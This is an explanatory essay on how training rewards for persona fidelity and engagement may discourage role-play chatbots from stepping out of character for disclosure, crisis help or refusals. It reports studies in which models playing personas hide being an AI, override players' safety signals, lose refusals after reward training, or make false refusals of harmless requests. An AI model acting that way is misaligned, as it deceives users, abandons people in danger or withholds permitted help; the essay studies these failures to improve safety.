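# When Role-Play Chatbots Are Rewarded for Staying in Character but Need to Step Out of It

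## What staying in character and stepping out of it mean

A role-play agent is a chatbot that speaks as a particular character, such as a detective, a vampire or an invented boyfriend. One designed for a lasting personal relationship with the user is usually called a companion. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2024 Character.AI, a platform where anyone can write and share a character, had over 28 million monthly users, and the companion app Replika had more than 30 million registered users.

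People use role-play characters for more than company. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read the descriptions of 2,468 Character.AI characters and 2,078 Reddit posts from the platform's users. They found mostly romance, often with a young man who holds power over the user, and long improvised stories in fantasy settings. The sixteen adults whom Deng and colleagues interviewed said they went to a character when they felt low, lonely or on edge.

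All of these people want immersion, the sense that nothing is interrupting the story and the character. Usually nothing needs to interrupt them, but sometimes a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a human, writes something that may be about their own life, or requests something the model should not provide. Stepping out of character means suspending the story in any way to deal with the real user.

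### How a general model comes to speak as someone

A large language model, a system that learns to continue text, produces the character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe two stages of training. During pre-training, the model learns to continue novels, speeches and forum threads. Doing that well takes some grasp of who is talking and what they want, so the model becomes able to write in many voices, much as an author can. Post-training then strengthens the replies that the developer prefers and refines one default character, which they call the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a model that stops playing a vampire to speak "as an AI" has switched to another character, the Assistant.

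A character card is a written description of the character a model is to play, including its name, traits, backstory and instructions. It is part of, or accompanies, the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and the user normally does not see. Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting, though creators may add a definition of up to 32,000 characters. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found definitions for only 4% of bots and long descriptions for 33%, so the model often has to rely mostly on the greeting. Researchers write fuller cards. Those in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) cover identity, speaking style, example dialogue and guidelines for the interaction, and those in *ANIMASK* (2026) add rules of the form "when this happens, the character does that", as well as facts that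 the character must not know.

The software sends the card to the model again for each reply, together with as much of the chat as fits. SillyTavern's *Character Design*, a documentation page for a program that people use to run such characters, lists what goes in with every request: the character's name, description, personality and scenario. Example dialogue drops out as the chat grows, and a long card leaves less room for the chat. Something a user mentioned about their own life on the first evening can therefore drop out while an instruction never to break character stays in. Newer models hold far more text than the ones on that page, so this happens later in a chat, but it can still happen.

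Platforms where users invent new characters in minutes rely on the card. Developers can also train a character into the model. Deng and colleagues note that this makes replies match the character more closely (higher persona fidelity), but takes too much data and computing power for such platforms.

Preference training also affects how the model plays a part. The model writes two or more replies to the same conversation, and a person, or sometimes another model, picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies by how likely people are to pick them. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely, or has it draft several replies and sends the user the one with the highest score. The choices can also come from engagement signals, which are things users do that a company treats as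 a sign of quality, such as continuing to chat or asking for a new version of a reply. If the choices or signals count against every reply that interrupts a story, the reward model has no way of learning that some interruptions were necessary. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests scoring honesty about being an AI separately. It also warns that a model might then learn to insert "As an AI..." into stories where nobody had asked.

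### Three reasons to stop the story

A disclosure tells the user that the speaker is an AI, or that it lacks a status the character claims, such as a medical licence. It corrects a belief, and the story can then continue unchanged. Disclosing the missing status matters because a user can know they are talking to software and still trust its "Doctor". *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) put the same probing questions to models with and without a professional role. Models without a role mentioned being an AI in at least 99.8% of replies, while those playing professionals such as a neurosurgeon or a financial advisor did so in 36.2%. The questions did not ask outright whether the speaker was an AI, so leaving this out was not exactly a lie, but it would have left a user's mistaken belief uncorrected.

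Crisis help is a response to a person who may be in danger. The chatbot needs to find out how they are and guide them towards people who can help. Someone in despair probably already knows that their chatbot boyfriend is a program, and reminding them does not relieve the despair.

A refusal withholds content, and it can succeed without the user noticing it, whereas a disclosure fails if nobody notices it. If a user asks a chemist character for a recipe that would work outside the story, the chemist can dismiss the question, or the scene can cut to the next morning. A model can also make a false refusal, which means turning down an acceptable request. Fiction gives a cautious model many chances to make this mistake, since many stories include poisonings that harm no one in real life.

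### One line, four replies

Suppose a user has spent weeks in a romance with Adrian, a chatbot character who keeps a lighthouse on an invented island. Late one night the user writes, "I'm so tired of this world. I just want to leave it and be with you." Within the story, this is a declaration of love, and "this world" means the mainland. But the user may also be talking about suicide, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell.

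The model can stay in character. "Then let the mainland keep its noise," Adrian says, and holds the lamp so that you can see the stairs. "There's room here." The user learns from this reply that the romance is going well. But if the user's line was about death, the same reply can read as an invitation to die, and the model hasn't asked what the user meant.

In an in-story redirect, the character changes the course of the scene, or declines something, in its own voice. "No," Adrian says, and puts the lamp down. "I don't want you to leave anything for me. What happened today? Who over there knows you're this tired?" This counts as stepping out because the reason for the change is the user and not the plot, though the label is a little awkward since the story never stops. The user can tell that Adrian does not want them gone, but not whether he is asking them or the heroine. They may well answer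 as the heroine, with an invented sister on the mainland, which gives the model no new information about the person typing.

In a plain break, the model drops Adrian's voice and speaks to the user directly as an AI: "I'm stepping out of the story for a moment. I'm an AI, not Adrian, and I can't tell whether that line was about the story or about you. Are you thinking about suicide? If you are, please talk to someone now. In the US you can call or text 988 at any hour. If it was only the story, tell me and we'll go on." The message makes clear who is speaking and what the question is, but the user may not know how to take it. Someone who came to Adrian because no one else was listening could read it as concern, or could conclude that Adrian will disappear whenever they are honest.

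An outside notice comes from a message, screen or second agent that is separate from the character. A panel in the app's own lettering covers the chat and reads, "We've paused this conversation. If you are thinking about hurting yourself, trained people are ready to talk, free and in confidence." A button below the text places the call. The user can tell that the help is real and comes from outside the story, but not what triggered the panel or whether a person has been reading the chat. If Adrian keeps talking about the weather after the panel closes, the user is left with two conflicting answers.

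*A Generative AI Driven Interactive Narrative Serious Game for Stress Relief* (2026) describes a small game with a notice of this kind. Each round of the player's conversation with a game character gets a score, and a score of zero halts the game and prompts the player to seek help from a local hospital or mental health institution. A system can therefore use one part to detect danger and another to tell the user about it.

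### Where the definitions strain

A chatbot playing a villain doesn't need to step out of character when it threatens the player, because the player holds no false belief, is in no danger and asked to be menaced. That changes when the player signals that the fear has become real. Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *RoleFUZZER*, wrote a brief for such a villain, the undead sorcerer Lord Malachar. He had to stay menacing and never admit that this was a game, but also de-escalate at once on a real-world safety signal, with "lantern" as the safeword. Simulated players then put pressure on these rules. Two models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B, overrode the player's signals in 58% and 62% of conversations. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in the opposite way, by breaking character in 73%. The test was designed to find failures, so these are not rates for ordinary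 play. The scoring also reflects a judgement about how to respond, because the brief asks Malachar to answer the safeword while "staying lightly in character", which is an in-story redirect. Haiku's breaks clustered where players tried to step outside the game, and anyone who thinks such a player deserves a plain break from character would probably count some of them as correct.

An actor who says "yes, I'm human" on stage deceives nobody, because the audience knows it is watching a play. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how people and chatbots build stories together, points out that novels, films and games have settled ways of marking fiction off from reality and that chatbot fiction still lacks them. Live-action role-players have safety protocols for "bleed", their word for a character's feelings spilling over into the player's own life.

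Gausen and colleagues treat being an AI as a fact about the system, and girlfriend and starship captain as roles it can perform. Under their rule, a model may stay in character and answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", but it must always answer "Are you human?" truthfully, even in a vampire story where the question might be part of the plot. This sometimes interrupts the story, but otherwise the model would have to guess from context whether the question is sincere, and it would lie to a sincere user whenever it guessed wrong. Current models don't follow the rule. In the same paper, a prompt that gave the model only a name, a sex and an age reduced how often it disclosed being an AI from almost 100% to under 50% in most of the text models.

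A rule that a chatbot should step out of character only when asked directly whether it is an AI also misses people who never ask directly. *RealityTest* (2026) asked 784 people to write or say what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Others asked whether the speaker was married, or proposed a video call. The scenarios came mainly from customer service and scams, and only 7 of the 356 reports they were based on involved companion or therapy bots, so the share could be quite different among companion users.

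A user who asks never to be reminded that Adrian is an AI already knows it, so a disclosure at that moment would correct nothing. But *RealityTest* says this awareness may fade in companion use, and the earlier request is a poor reason to deceive a user who later asks in earnest. The request also doesn't cover crisis help, which a user needs regardless of what they believe about Adrian. In practice, a user's request can look identical in a prompt to an instruction from someone trying to deceive the user. When the researchers told their best-performing models never to say they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%.

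Last, Adrian might give the helpline number himself, in his own voice. This is crisis help through an in-story redirect, with no disclosure. The number works, but the user may take it for a prop. Measurements can also miss the crisis help. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) sorts replies into fully, somewhat and not role-playing, largely by whether the model mentions being an AI. On that scale, Adrian giving the helpline number would probably count as fully role-playing, the same as Adrian holding the lamp on the stairs.

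### Four views

Deng and colleagues state as a principle that keeping a persona coherent must never come before the user's safety. People who agree on that still disagree about who should step out of character, and how. Some want the model to drop the character and speak plainly as an AI whenever the real user needs it to. Others think the character can set limits and offer help from inside the story, where the user is already listening. Others would leave the character as it is and use a separate message, screen or agent to intervene. And some hold that adults who know they are talking to an AI may choose an uninterrupted story.

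## How training rewards staying in character

Under three of the four views, the story should stop, or at least change, when the real user needs it to. If the model playing the character is to do this itself, it has to keep doing so after training that mostly scores how good the story is.

Companies publish little about that process, though Meta has published the most. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Work began in January 2024, and every version went through much the same loop. The team collected conversations, trained reward models on them, used the reward models to train a new chat model, tested it, and began again with the conversations it produced.

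### Choosing the better reply

Most of the reward in Meta's system comes from annotators, who pick the more engaging of two replies. The reward model gives each reply a score r in the light of the character's description and the conversation so far, which the formula below calls x. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

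This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the annotator picks the first reply. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts the scores a lot.

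The reward model's input, x, includes the conversation, so the model could learn to score a reply that plainly breaks character low in the middle of a vampire romance but high when the user has written about dying. To learn the latter, it would need examples in which annotators preferred such a reply to a user who had written about dying. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, which is a poor way to judge a reply to somebody in despair.

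They also answered two standing questions about replies: whether a reply was a false refusal, and whether it was "templated", meaning a stock phrase that turns up repeatedly. Both are real faults in a companion, which shouldn't keep declining harmless scenes in the same words. But a good crisis message is deliberately a stock phrase, so the second question could mark it as a fault, and neither question covers replies that carried on when they should have stopped.

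In a separate task, annotators checked persona fidelity. They mildly challenged the model, tagged replies that broke the character's description, and wrote a better reply if both candidates failed. By another model's judgment, the share of replies that violated the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. On a broader set of conversations it fell less, from about 27% in the first version to 16% in the fifteenth. A violation could be the wrong tone, a lost personality trait, or a refusal to discuss an appropriate topic. The word "appropriate" leaves room for correct refusals, so these figures do not show that the model stopped making them. But if a character's creator has written "never admit you are an AI", an honest disclosure violates the literal instructions.

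### Learning from what users do next

Chai, a companion platform, had earlier trained a reward model without annotators. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 50 million partial conversations labelled by users' behaviour. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back and not engaging if the user left. Other schemes used regenerated replies as bad examples and high star ratings as good ones. The chatbot, which was tiny by current standards, drafted several replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one to send. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who kept coming back rose by more than 30%.

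Suppose a user tells Adrian something true about their own life, the model breaks character to give a helpline number, and the user closes the app and calls the number. This is a very good outcome, but Chai's simplest scheme labels the reply 0, the same as a reply that bored the user into leaving.

Using a reward model to pick among a chatbot's drafts can also keep users from seeing it break character, without any change to the chatbot. Suppose each draft has a 50% chance of plainly breaking character, and the reward model always ranks those drafts last. With four independent drafts, the user sees a break only if all four contain one, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If the reward model ranked those drafts first, the user would see a break about 94% of the time.

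Meta's version of the signal is p(continue), the predicted probability that the user continues the conversation within 10 minutes of a reply. Nie and colleagues also tried to predict heart reactions, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback. They used only the p(continue) and thumbs-up predictions, to help select replies for the chat model to imitate. They kept both out of reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model generates replies and learns to favour those that score well, because the model could raise its score by exploiting quirks in the signals.

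Users usually give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model scores long answers above questions. But the user who wrote "I just want to leave it and be with you" most needed a clarifying question from Adrian.

Annotators' choices therefore remained the main reward, but Meta judged each version by engagement. In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. On user conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep that win rate below 65%. This cap protects engagement from a faulty score, but it would not protect replies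 that step out of character if they lower engagement.

MiniMax, the company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, uses similar signals more directly. In *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her* (2026), it explains that its M2-her model learns from regenerations and from how long people stay, and that session length predicts satisfaction better than the number of turns. Before training, the company filters these signals for bias and discards those below a quality floor. It also found that people press "regenerate" mostly at turning points such as a confession, looking for a perfect version of the moment. A declaration of love that might also be about suicide is such a turning point. If the model plainly broke character there, any user who meant only the story would probably regenerate the reply, and perhaps so would some who meant more than the story.

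### When leaving the character counts as a mistake

Fidelity scores penalise a chatbot for leaving character by definition, while engagement signals penalise it only if users react badly. MiniMax's test, Role-Play Bench, has models play both the character and the user for 100 turns, after which a judge model looks for errors in the character's lines. The test focuses on errors because, MiniMax reasons, people disagree about the best reply from a moody character but largely agree about a wrong one. The list of errors includes out-of-character breaks, under story logic, and "AI silence", a reply that gives the user nothing to respond to.

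MiniMax takes some account of this problem, since its test also has a criterion called "interaction boundary", which requires the model to balance safety with emotional interaction. But a reply that plainly breaks character when necessary could score higher on that criterion and lower on story logic, and the published criteria do not rank one above the other. This conflict may rarely come up in the test, because models play both sides of the conversation and nobody in it can be in danger.

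Academic methods treat breaks in much the same way. *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of rewards to reduce out-of-character replies. Before replying, the model must name which of ten aspects of the character, such as knowledge, style or worldview, matters most at that point. It earns reward for naming the right aspect, describing it correctly, and sharing words with a reference reply. A plain break shares few words with a reply in Adrian's voice, so it would earn little of that last reward unless the reference reply were itself a plain break. Much therefore depends on who writes the references and for which situations. *CRPO* (2026), which also rewards character-centred reasoning, mentions content safety as a general consideration but concentrates on the algorithm.

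Some methods that make rewards more specific to a character could also make a chatbot less likely to learn to step out of it. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses a defect in training where generic phrases that score well with the reward model get as much credit as phrases only this character would use. It gives more credit to words that depend on the character's profile. A plain break from character uses the same words for every character, so even when a break wins, this weighting would probably give it less credit than an in-character reply that won by the same margin.

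### What Meta's safety measures cover

Meta handles safety mostly outside the preference scores. Nie and colleagues adopted the safety standards of Llama 3.1, the general model they started from, to reduce both safety violations and false refusals. Classifiers, models that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, check new and edited characters. They also check users' messages and the model's replies during a chat, and the system rejects whatever fails. Before release, a new version has to pass automatic tests and withstand testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

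The chat model also learns from safety examples in two early stages of training, first by imitating good replies and then from pairs of better and worse ones. The team describes the second stage as a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes. Reinforcement learning comes last, with what the team calls "a more dedicated focus on optimizing engagement metrics".

Meta does not rely only on the training reward to keep its characters safe. It also uses a classifier that may stop a dangerous message from reaching the user. But blocking a message is closer to a refusal than to crisis help, because something still has to write the message the user needs.

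The refusal figures are hard to interpret. On users' conversations, false refusals fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%. On internal test conversations, they rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and then settled around 20%. Nie and colleagues attribute the peaks to over-cautious safety tuning that later versions corrected, and they may well be right. But a low rate can come from better judgement or from refusing less across the board, since a model that never refuses anything has no false refusals. Distinguishing the two would also require, for the same versions, the share of requests that the model should have refused but did not. The fall in "preachy" replies, from about 25% to under 18%, is ambiguous in the same way. Some of the lost replies were surely tiresome, but others may have been a character asking whether the user was all right.

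### A worked example

None of these companies publishes the weights it gives to each goal, but invented numbers can show how the trade-off works. This example assumes that Adrian's user really was talking about suicide. Three of the replies each get a score between 0 and 1 for fidelity, the chance that the user continues, and safety.

| Reply | Fidelity | Continuation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
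| Stay in character | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| In-story redirect | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plain break | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Let safety have weight w, and split the remaining 1 − w between fidelity and continuation in the ratio 5:3. The total is then w × safety + (1 − w) × (5 × fidelity + 3 × continuation) / 8, which works out as follows:

- staying in character: 0.8625 − 0.6625w
- in-story redirect: 0.725 − 0.125w
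- plain break: 0.175 + 0.825w

Staying in character earns the highest reward when w, the weight on safety, is below about 0.26. The redirect earns the most between about 0.26 and 0.58, and the plain break does so only above that. Even if a company gave safety half of the total weight, more than either of the other goals, training would still never favour the plain break.

Whether that is a failure depends on how safe the redirect is, which is one of the points on which the four views differ. Someone who thinks the user will answer Adrian's question as the heroine might score the redirect's safety at 0.3. The redirect then doesn't win at any weight. Staying in character wins up to about w = 0.46, and the plain break wins above that. Someone who thinks the question works nearly as well from Adrian as from an AI might score the redirect's safety at 0.9, and it then wins from about w = 0.16 to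 about w = 0.85.

A weighted sum lets a high score on one goal make up for a low score on another. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Kuaishou GameMind Lab, 2026) describes a stricter rule for game characters, in which the reward is the lowest of three scores for format, length and repetition. Each score is either 0 or 1, so a single failure makes the reward zero. Adrian's plain break would fail on length alone, because it has about 300 characters and the rule allows 100 characters of speech, although 100 characters hold more in Chinese than in English.

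KuaiRP's rule includes neither fidelity nor safety, but a developer might apply it to the three scores in the table, hoping that a dangerous reply could then not make up for its danger by being charming. The redirect would get 0.6 and win if the model had drafted one. If it hadn't, staying in character would win despite being the least safe reply. It would get 0.2 for its poor safety, while the plain break, the safest reply, would get 0.1 for its poor fidelity.

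This reverses if the developer exempts justified exits by leaving fidelity out of their score. The plain break's lowest score is then its 0.3 for continuation, which is enough to beat staying. An exemption also works in the weighted sum. If both justified kinds of stepping out get full marks for fidelity, staying wins only when w is below about 0.03, and the plain break wins once w reaches about 0.22.

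### From the reward to the missing exit

People who worry about these rewards argue that they will make a model step out of character less often for users who need it to. The argument assumes that a reply that leaves the story loses at least as much reward for fidelity and engagement as it gains for safety, and that training makes low-scoring replies rarer. It also assumes that the model does not distinguish needed exits from needless ones well enough for only the needless ones to disappear.

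The claim that breaking character lowers scores is well supported for fidelity, at least for plain breaks, because MiniMax counts them as errors. Redirecting the user within the story may lower the score very little. For engagement, the claim is a guess. A user who reads "Are you thinking about suicide?" might well reply within 10 minutes, which would count in the question's favour under p(continue).

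One objection to the claim about weight is that developers teach safety separately, and that lesson may hold. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well such a lesson survives a later reward that opposes it. They taught a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of principles, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. This is "character training" in another sense, because the character is the model's own rather than a fictional part. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written in one style and penalised it for answering the same requests when they were written in plain words.

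Halfway through training, the models with the principles gave harmful answers to 60% of the restyled requests, compared with 82% for the model without them. By the end, their rate was nearly as high as that model's. Continuing to reward the principles on some of the other prompts slowed the increase further, but the rate still reached 65%. In the models with the principles, 92% of harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply. Putting the principles back into the prompt did not restore the refusals.

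This is a much harsher test than an engagement reward, which reinforces harm only by accident. After the same training, the model without the principles still refused nearly all the plainly worded requests, so what it had learned depended on the style. Fiction is also a style, so a model could stay careful in ordinary conversation but become careless in a romance story, and a safety test made up of plain questions would miss this.

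A second objection is that Meta removes conversations that fail its safety checks before annotators see them. If this removes most conversations about suicide, the reward model is trained on very few in which annotators preferred staying in character to breaking it, which weakens the argument. But it is also trained on very few in which they preferred breaking character. The chat model's behaviour in a crisis would then depend on its safety examples and on whatever carries over from many ordinary romances in which breaking character was the wrong thing to do.

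Some evidence suggests that habits carry over like this. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play 95 characters, with a separate model for each. The original model refused 98.46% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the role-play models refused 74.78% on average. Refusals fell further for more villainous characters. These models are small and now old, and they learned by imitating example dialogues, not from rewards. Refusing a harmful request also differs from noticing that a user is in trouble. Even so, this is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of the concern.

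Other results suggest that role-play training does not have to weaken a model's refusals. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) found that role-play in the training data usually harmed safety, including for Llama-3, but sometimes improved it for Mistral and Qwen2. Kuaishou's 8-billion-parameter model refused more after role-play training. Its score for avoiding political topics rose from 81.95 to 97.36 out of 100, and its score for refusing sexual content rose from 95.20 to 98.16. Nearly all of the rise came from the imitation stage, not the reward. The dialogues it imitated came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet talking to simulated users who sometimes attacked it, so they probably contained good refusals. In Tang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewarding fidelity barely changed either measure of morality. The content of the training examples seems to matter more than whether they are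 role-play.

The largest rise in the Kuaishou results, from 42.49 to 74.68, needs more caution. It was in "adversarial robustness", which measures whether the model keeps to its character and its rules when a user tries to pull it out of them. This is useful when a player wants to break the game, but a frightened player who is trying to stop the game may look much the same to the model, and staying in character would then be the wrong response.

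Developers who want faithful role-play also have a reason to weaken safety training. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) had five open models play 211 characters and found that all five played immoral characters worse than moral ones. In scenes with several characters, the gap was between 5.89 and 9.22 points. In another comparison, the gap widened from 4.53 to 7.63 points after a model was trained on people's preferences, the usual way to make a model better behaved. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found a similar decline as characters became less moral and presents it as a side effect of safety training. Jun and colleagues' remedy strengthens the suppressed traits while the model is writing, without retraining it. A more convincing villain is not dangerous in itself, but a developer trying to create one may weaken the same training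 that makes the model break character when a real person needs it to.

A third objection is that the reward may have little to do with why models stay in character, because a prompt alone can change how often a model refuses. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups of people, a task from a classic experiment on favouritism. In one version, the model declined 23.8% of the time. Adding a sentence that described it as warm and cooperative cut this to 2.5%, and adding one that described it as sceptical and independent cut it to 1.9%. In another version, where the groups were openly fictional, either sentence cut refusals from 10.0% to 3.8%. Bose tested only one model, on a task far removed from companionship, but the model was not trained between conditions. The short persona prompt that made models disclose less in Gausen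 and colleagues' tests also worked without any training.

When a companion fails to step out of character, its character card may be the whole explanation. To separate the card's effect from the training's, a researcher would have to test one model before and after it was rewarded for fidelity or engagement, using the same cards and the same users in trouble, and count how often it stepped out. None of these studies did that. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals before and after imitation, Kuaishou's lab counted them after each stage of its training, and Nie and colleagues counted false refusals from version to version. Safety scores for finished companion models can't separate the two effects either, because they include no measurement from before the training. The claim that these rewards suppress needed exits is therefore still an inference from how the reward scores work. The inference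 is reasonable for plain breaks from character but weak for redirects within the story.

### Repairing the reward

The exemption in the worked example needs a judge, human or machine, to decide which exits are justified, and the judge will make mistakes. Suppose one conversation in a thousand calls for an exit, and the judge catches it but also wrongly exempts 1% of the rest. The judge will then grant about ten wrong exemptions for each right one. That seems likely to produce a model that keeps interrupting harmless stories, as Gausen and colleagues feared with "As an AI...".

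The judge need not be very accurate if exits are exempt only from the fidelity score. In a harmless scene, staying in character is safe and scores 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, so its lowest score is 0.8. A needless break that is wrongly exempted from the fidelity score still gets 0.3 for continuation, so it loses. If the developer also exempts exits from the continuation score, the plain break in the crisis rises to 1.0, above the redirect's 0.6. But the needless break in the harmless scene also rises to 1.0, above staying in character, so each of those ten mistakes teaches the model to interrupt. A developer who wants plain breaks to win in a crisis therefore needs a far more accurate judge than one who only wants them to beat staying in character.

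Changes to the training data could also help. Meta's annotators already mark whether a reply was a false refusal, and they could mark at the same time whether it stayed in character when it should have stepped out. A developer could also collect pairs of conversations that end in the same line, one plainly fictional and one not, and label breaking character as the worse reply in the first and the better reply in the second. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs could no longer do well by penalizing every break from character.

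Another possibility is to let the model think outside the role. *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project by Fudan University and MiniMax, trains a model to write two kinds of thought. The first is a hidden plan in the third person, in which the model works out whom it is playing and what the scene requires. The second is the character's inner voice, which is part of the story and visible to the user. The model could ask a question such as "is this still the heroine talking?" in the hidden plan without breaking the user's immersion.

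As built, HER gives the model little reason to ask whether it should step out of character. A judge model compares the visible reply with one from a frozen earlier version, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The judge never sees the hidden plan, so if the plan correctly concludes that the user is in danger and the model breaks character, the reward depends on how the judge rates the break as role-play. Showing the judge the plan would create a different problem, because a model rewarded for its reasoning can learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. Khursheed and colleagues did not score their model's reasoning, and they cite this as recommended practice. It seems safer to keep the plan hidden from the judge and teach the judge when a break is right.

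Zhao and colleagues changed the training but not the scoring. For each example dialogue, they compared how strongly two versions of the model favoured the reply, one prompted to play the character and one prompted to be unsafe. If the unsafe version favoured it more, they marked the example as risky. The model still learned from risky examples, but a penalty kept its behaviour on them close to the original model's. With ordinary role-play training on ten characters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average refusal rate over three sets of harmful requests fell from 95.06% to 72.97%. With Zhao and colleagues' method, it fell only to 87.08%, and the model played its characters about as well. The same method might preserve a model's ability to step out of character if a developer could write a prompt for a version that never does, though nobody has tried this.

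*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* reports that safety usually held or improved when the training data contained sentences reminding the model that it was a language model, and that adding role-play to the same data then did little harm. Such sentences are hard to place in a companion's training data. In the middle of Adrian's dialogue, they would teach the model to interrupt him, and training on a fidelity score would then teach it to stop. Separate examples in which the model speaks as itself might keep the safety benefit without interrupting the role-play.

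## The view that the character itself should break off plainly

Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has worked on suicide prevention for decades and has had suicidal thoughts herself, wants chatbots to say they are machines whenever a user mentions such thoughts. She suggested to Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, that they repeat the same words every time: "I'm a machine. Real human connection matters."

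Whiteside was talking about chatbots in general, not about fiction. But a chatbot playing a lighthouse keeper can't say that it is a machine and stay in character, so following her advice in role-play means plainly breaking character. Gausen and colleagues' rule that a model must always answer "Are you human?" truthfully often has the same effect. On this view, the character should therefore break off when a user sincerely asks who is speaking or when there are signs that the real user may be in danger. It also makes sense to break off when the user signals that they want to leave the story. A chatbot can make most refusals in character.

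### What a good response has to do

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes Question, Persuade, Refer, a method that crisis lines use and members of the public can learn. A person trained in it, called a gatekeeper, asks directly whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves, persuades them to seek care, and refers them to people who can provide it. The paper is a primer for a workshop run by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with researchers and civil society. While Saltz and Leibowicz were preparing it, someone they consulted asked whether chatbots might serve as gatekeepers. Because gatekeepers don't treat anyone, the role is more modest than a therapist's and more plausible for the model behind Adrian.

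The primer also warns that a chatbot that cuts off the conversation may harm a user in crisis by abandoning them. A chatbot that breaks character plainly should therefore stop the role-play but keep talking with the user.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) turns clinicians' expectations into a test. One language model plays 100 users with different levels of suicide risk, and another judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them, guides the user to human care, keeps up a supportive conversation, and observes the boundaries of an AI, which includes reminding the user of its limits. Adrian could notice signs of risk, ask about them, comfort the user and mention a helpline in his own voice, but he couldn't remind the user of an AI's limits that way.

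The plain break in the earlier lighthouse example would probably do well on most of this, but it is weak on support. It offers to continue the role-play if the line was only part of the story, but offers only a phone number if the line was about the user. A better version would add that the AI will keep talking with the user while they decide whether to call.

Clinicians who used the rubric on the same conversations had an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so they evidently share an idea of what a safe reply looks like. Their agreement doesn't establish that such replies prevent deaths, and Belli and colleagues say that they measure safety rather than effectiveness. The reported results are also for general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, not for companion chatbots in the middle of a romance.

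### The case against leaving it to Adrian

The argument for a plain break runs roughly as follows:

1. At certain moments, the user needs a truthful answer, a question or an offer of help that works only if they take it as meant for them.
2. A user who is deep in a story may take anything the character says as part of the story.
3. The model often can't tell when this has happened, because the user's next line may be in character too.
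4. A plain break makes clear who is speaking and to whom.
5. An unnecessary break does much less damage than a missed crisis.

At those moments, then, the model should drop the character's voice.

This view depends mostly on the claim that users may take the character's words as part of the story, as with the invented sister on the mainland. The story's vocabulary makes this worse. Whiteside told Frances that chatbots need hard stops on language that romanticises suicide, such as "going home". A love story set on an island is full of such phrases, including Adrian's "There's room here". Even a well-meant redirect has to use the same kind of language. Still, neither Whiteside nor Belli and colleagues measured how often users mistake a character's sincere question for dialogue.

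Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Let p be the chance that an ambiguous line is about the user's own life. Let d be how much more likely a plain break is than a redirect to get a user in danger to help. Let L be how many times worse it is to leave that user without help than to interrupt a harmless scene. If a redirect costs a harmless scene nothing, the break is the better choice when

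p × d × L > 1 − p

Suppose L is 1,000. If the break is ten percentage points more likely to work (d = 0.1), it is worth making whenever the line has more than about a 1% chance of being real. If it is only one percentage point more likely to work, that chance has to be above 9%. If users understand Adrian perfectly well, d is zero and the break is never worth making. If a break frightens people into silence, d is negative and the break does harm. Supporters and opponents can therefore agree on how bad a missed crisis is and still disagree about the break because they estimate d differently.

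### What an operator can switch off

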